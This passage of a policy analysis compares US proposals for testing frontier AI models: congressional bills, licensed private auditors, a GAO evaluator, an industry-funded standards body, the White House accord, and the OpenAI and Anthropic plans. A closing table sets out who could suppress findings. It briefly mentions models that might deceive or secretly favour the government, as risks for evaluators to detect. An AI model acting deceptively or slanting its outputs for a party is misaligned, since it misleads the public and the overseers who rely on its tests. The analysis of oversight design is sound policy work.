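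The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which is twice the 2026 appropriation but less than IFP's reduced $26 million plan. Congress would still have to vote for the money each year. Transformer reports that some members tried to add more, but a House rule capped the amount at $20 million. The centre would also expire five years after the bill became law. If the bill became law this winter, the centre would close before most of the sixth year's money arrived.

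According to Transformer, the bill calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Under the June text, the secretary "may" conduct the study but is not required to. The text mentions only new locations within the Commerce Department, though some lawmakers have discussed the departments of Energy, War and State because Commerce's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety testing. Energy has national-security laboratories, but it would also want to protect its supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

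The Science Committee has its own reason to prefer NIST, which it oversees, because it could lose influence over the centre if the centre moved to War or State. Committees do care about losing influence. For example, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

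### Licensed private verifiers

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored H.R. 9363, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a much more ambitious draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would authorise $100 million a year for the centre for three years. Transformer says the draft would take the centre out of NIST but leave it in the Commerce Department. The centre could also charge fees to large developers and spend the money without another vote in Congress. This would make its budget harder to cut, but part of that budget would come from the companies it oversees.

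The draft's main innovation is independent verification organisations, private bodies that the centre's director would license to audit developers. A developer would have to hire one if it had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million. Every six months, the organisation would audit the developer's safety policies and how well it follows them, so the audits are not a test that each model has to pass before release.

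These auditors would have much stronger rights than METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer would have to give them unredacted documents and access to its staff and systems, and their reports would have to describe any important limit on that access. The reports would go to the director, who would publish only periodic summaries of the combined results. State attorneys general could ask for copies, which would make it harder for a federal official to hide an unfavorable report.

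Under the draft, an auditor that decided an earlier favourable finding no longer held would have seven days to tell the director. The developer would then have to say within another seven days what it would do, and the auditor would give an opinion on whether that response was enough. Transformer points out that nothing in the draft forces the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations.

Under the draft, auditors would also have to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That judgement is partly a policy choice, though it looks like a finding. Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 billion of damage and will bring $2 billion in benefits. The expected damage is $500 million, so the model could pass. A more cautious auditor could give a disaster of that size more weight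 than its expected damage, and fail the model. The director would approve each auditor's methods in advance, but a private company would still decide how much risk the public should bear.

Because developers would choose among the licensed auditors, they could shop for a lenient one, as banks did with credit ratings. The draft discourages leniency by requiring the director to revoke an auditor's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The director could also order a second audit to see whether the results can be reproduced. But the centre would test models itself and also license the only other bodies with a legal right to inspect the companies, so an auditor might hesitate to contradict it.

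The draft's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal activity. Auditors would therefore have little reason to check whether a model secretly favoured the government, which is the danger that worries Dillingham and colleagues.

The centre's new role would expire after three years, and developers would have a year to arrange their first audit, so Congress would have only about two years of experience on which to judge the system.

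The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws, which lost it the support of most Democrats. On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it would have stopped states from adding new duties on third-party audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan announced a rewrite that would leave stricter state laws in force. Its full text was still unpublished ten days later, so it is uncertain how many of the June draft's licensing rules will remain.

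Under the rewrite, the federal law would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A state could then require its own stricter audit, giving the public a second result to check against the first. Technology companies that want a single national rulebook would get less uniformity.

The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported on 24 November that House Republicans hoped to pass their summer AI bill before January. The funding it describes, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, matches the June draft. But Democrats will soon control both houses and have little reason to accept a weaker bill now. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for rules on frontier models, though a Republican president makes the outcome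 uncertain.

### The Federation of American Scientists' two plans

The Federation of American Scientists published the plan that would make the centre's director the president's principal adviser on AI risks. The strengthened centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, then $67 million to $155 million a year. It would need a computing facility cut off from other networks and able to resist attacks by foreign states, though perhaps with only 128 to 512 advanced chips. If the government didn't build a secure enough facility in time, the centre could not safely hold model weights or run some of the most important tests.

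The commerce secretary or the president could still suppress a finding, since the plan has no rules on dismissal or publication. But after three years, Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO) would review the centre's effectiveness, and the National Academies would examine its science. Three years is a long time in AI, but none of the other plans includes a comparable review of the evaluator's methods.

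The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development centre. An outside organisation runs this kind of centre under a long-term government contract, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The main advantage is that a contractor can pay more than a government office. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most government workers, and senior researchers can earn five times that limit or more. A contractor can also hire faster.

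A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a full-scale version, the plan cites the Software Engineering Institute, a similar laboratory with about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. Recent laboratories of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up, and several generations of AI models would be released and superseded in that time.

The plan cites experts who think a good sponsor decides what a laboratory should study and lets the laboratory decide how. This would suit an AI evaluator because it would keep officials out of the scoring. But the sponsor can also replace the laboratory, which gives it more control in practice. The Department of Homeland Security created its first such laboratory in 2004 and announced a successor four years later. A contractor that wanted to keep running the AI laboratory would therefore have a reason to avoid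 reports the Commerce Department didn't want to see.

The plan would let researchers publish freely but wouldn't stop Commerce from withholding an evaluation. The existing centre would oversee the laboratory and could check its results, but anyone who controlled the centre could also influence the laboratory. The laboratory's duties would also conflict, because it would help Commerce promote exports of American AI while judging which models might need export controls.

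The federation has no obvious commercial interest in either plan. But both memos were written to persuade the sitting administration, which may be why they emphasise American leadership and propose no limit on the commerce secretary's power over results.

### An evaluator that answers to Congress

GAO would be the obvious place for an evaluator outside the executive branch. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single fifteen-year term and can't be dismissed by the president. Removal requires impeachment or a joint resolution of Congress on grounds stated in law. GAO also has experience assessing new technology, a job it partly took over after the Office of Technology Assessment closed.

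Congress could still put pressure on the evaluator. In 2025, after GAO found that the Trump administration had unlawfully withheld money, a House committee proposed cutting GAO's budget by almost half. The final budget kept GAO's funding about the same, but an evaluator that upset the majority party could expect similar treatment. It would be safest when different parties controlled the two houses, since neither party could cut its budget alone.

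Federal agencies must reply in writing to GAO's recommendations within 180 days, which is far too slow for a new AI model. Congress also couldn't give GAO the power to block a release. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress can't give executive powers to the comptroller general, who heads GAO, because Congress can remove that official. This limit would keep GAO's findings separate from the government's decisions, though people who want an evaluator that can block releases will see it as a defect.

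The harder problem is access to models. GAO has a legal right to the records of government agencies but not to a private company's unreleased models. Developers might be reluctant to share them with a body that works for hundreds of politicians, many of whom want to investigate the industry. Congress would have to give GAO the right to test models, or at least to see everything the existing centre has found.

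Either right would help end Congress's dependence on the White House for information about frontier AI. The second would be cheaper and wouldn't divide the few qualified testers between two bodies, but GAO would then repeat any mistake in the original tests.

### A standards body that the industry pays for

Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July 2026. Nguyen and colleagues explain that he would model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers, is funded by them, and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later be required for releasing a model in the United States.

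Within days, the White House was reportedly reviewing a similar plan with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported in October that Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, might let the industry set up a body of this kind. Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he knows how FINRA works.

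Such a body could pay its testers well and would not depend on Congress for money. But the industry would have obvious ways to influence it. FINRA tries to prevent this by giving public members a majority on its board, although Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members can gradually develop conflicts of interest too. FINRA's record is mixed. It and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without discovering his fraud, partly because he ran the fraud through an advisory business outside their authority. An AI body could similarly miss problems in models that developers use only internally.

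Nguyen and colleagues' description of the plan also leaves unclear what would happen after a bad result, and whether developers would have to pass the tests or only take part in them. Google would gain in either case. It would help pay for, and perhaps help design, the body that tests its models, and it could afford the fees more easily than a new competitor. The industry could also point to the body as a reason not to create a public regulator.

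Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom work at the Council on Foreign Relations, would keep the idea of a private body but split its work into three parts with separate funding:

- Standards, which define what counts as "safe" and "tested", would get no money from AI companies.
- Infrastructure, meaning the shared testing software and equipment, could get industry money through an engineering group such as MLCommons.
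- Evaluation would go to institutions with a record of serving the public, such as the research organisation RAND working with a civil-rights group.

Under the plan, a developer could pay for the test equipment without influencing the pass mark. The plan would also give seats to allied governments and public-interest groups, and testers would certify a company's continuing procedures instead of one model on one day.

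The split would probably reduce the industry's influence, but people who design a test often need to help interpret it, as Thurnherr and colleagues argued, and shared software could cause every evaluator to make the same mistake. RAND also does a great deal of work for the American government, so officials might have influence where companies did not. Nguyen and colleagues don't say where the neutral money would come from. They also have a modest interest in the plan, because it gives important roles to research institutions and a "neutral convener", and think tanks like theirs would be natural candidates.

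### The auditors in the White House accord

Of these designs, only the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is already in effect. President Trump and six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of controls. A company monitors its models, an internal team makes sure the monitoring works, an external auditor reviews it, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the rest.

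The White House set dates for these steps after meeting the companies on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the minimum standards they would audit against are due, and the board committees may first meet before the auditors have found anything.

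The company hires the auditor, and none of the announced terms requires it to publish the results, so it could easily keep a bad finding secret. Only the company has to act on such a finding. The board committee is supposed to be independent of management, but the White House may still be able to influence it. Nvidia is one of the six signatories, and Lau and colleagues report that its board reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November after President Trump lobbied the board directly.

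El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that the accord appears to have no legal force and that nothing released by early October gave the task force a role in enforcing it. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman sits on the task force, might still be able to act, since it can bring cases against companies that break public promises. But the same administration would decide whether to bring the case.

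The accord suits both sides. The president, who has ruled out federal regulation of AI, can point to a safety policy, and the companies can tell Congress that a law is unnecessary. The accord may still do some good, as AISI's confidential test of GPT-5 did.

The task force could also become a source of information. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force has told developers to report incidents. Its own report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around early February.

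### Should the government be able to block a release?

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether the government should be able to block a model's release after testing it. Anthropic's proposal would allow this. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) would require the most capable models to undergo an evaluation by CAISI before release, once the centre had enough staff and equipment. The centre would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a model. The developer would make the final decision, publish the centre's findings and explain how it had responded.

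OpenAI's plan guards against suppression better than most of the others, because a developer would have to disclose the findings even if a minister disliked them. A developer could still summarise them flatteringly, so the law would also have to let the centre publish its own version. OpenAI also warns against "a single institutional gatekeeper" and proposes letting other testers use a model before or during the official evaluation, which would allow outsiders to check the centre's work.

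The deadline is the weak point, because the developer could release the model without penalty if the centre didn't finish on time, even for lack of staff. In the earlier example of an evaluator with three teams, six models a year would go on sale untested. Developers would therefore gain from an evaluator that was short of money, although OpenAI asks Congress to fund the centre properly first. Without any deadline, the centre could delay a safe model indefinitely, so the main question is what should happen when time runs out.

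A power to block releases would reverse the incentive, because developers would want a well-funded evaluator that could clear their models quickly. It would also stop a company from releasing a model it knew had failed. But more would depend on each result, so developers and officials would have stronger reasons to interfere with the tests. Giving the power to a separate official would protect the evaluator from some of that pressure.

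Both companies are defending their interests. OpenAI would keep control of its releases, and the federal law it wants would override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety, and a rule that could stop its less careful rivals would help it commercially. It also knows from the letter about Mythos and Fable that the government can already restrict a model. Anthropic might be better off with a blocking power that has fixed criteria and a right of appeal than with another letter.

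OpenAI's plan wouldn't remove that danger either. It limits what the evaluator can do, but the commerce secretary would still have export controls.

### The designs compared

The entries are judgements based on the proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Design | Who could suppress a finding | Who must act on it | Who else could check it | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | The commerce secretary, and perhaps the developer | Nobody | AISI, if the centre shares its results | Wide support, but little protection |
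| Draft Great American AI Act | The centre's director, unless states have copies | The developer must answer but need not comply | The centre, which also licenses the auditors | Deep access, but developers choose their auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Depends on the unpublished rewrite | Depends on the rewrite | States with stricter audit laws | More outside checks, but less uniform rules |
| Strengthened centre | The commerce secretary or the president | Nobody, though the president would hear of it | GAO and the National Academies, after three years | More influence, but more political pressure |
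| Federally funded laboratory | The Commerce Department, through the contract | Nobody | The existing centre | Better staff, but a slow start and a sponsor to please |
| Evaluator in GAO | Congress, mainly through the budget | Agencies must reply to recommendations | The existing centre and the NSA | Independence from the president, but no right to test models yet |
| Hassabis's standards body | A board that depends on industry money | Unclear; developers would eventually have to take part | Its government supervisor | Steady money and expertise, but dependence on developers |
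| Split of standards, infrastructure and evaluation | Officials who classify results, or the evaluators' funders | Nobody named | Other evaluators using the same tools | Less industry influence, but more coordination and shared errors |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer's own staff and board | Nobody with a stated right to do so | A quick start, but no enforcement |
| OpenAI's proposal | The developer, by publishing selectively | The developer must respond in public | Outside testers with early access | Faster releases, but a developer can ignore a warning |
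| Anthropic's proposal | Depends on who controls the evaluator | The government, which can block the release | Depends on who else gets access | Dangerous models can be stopped, but each test attracts more pressure |
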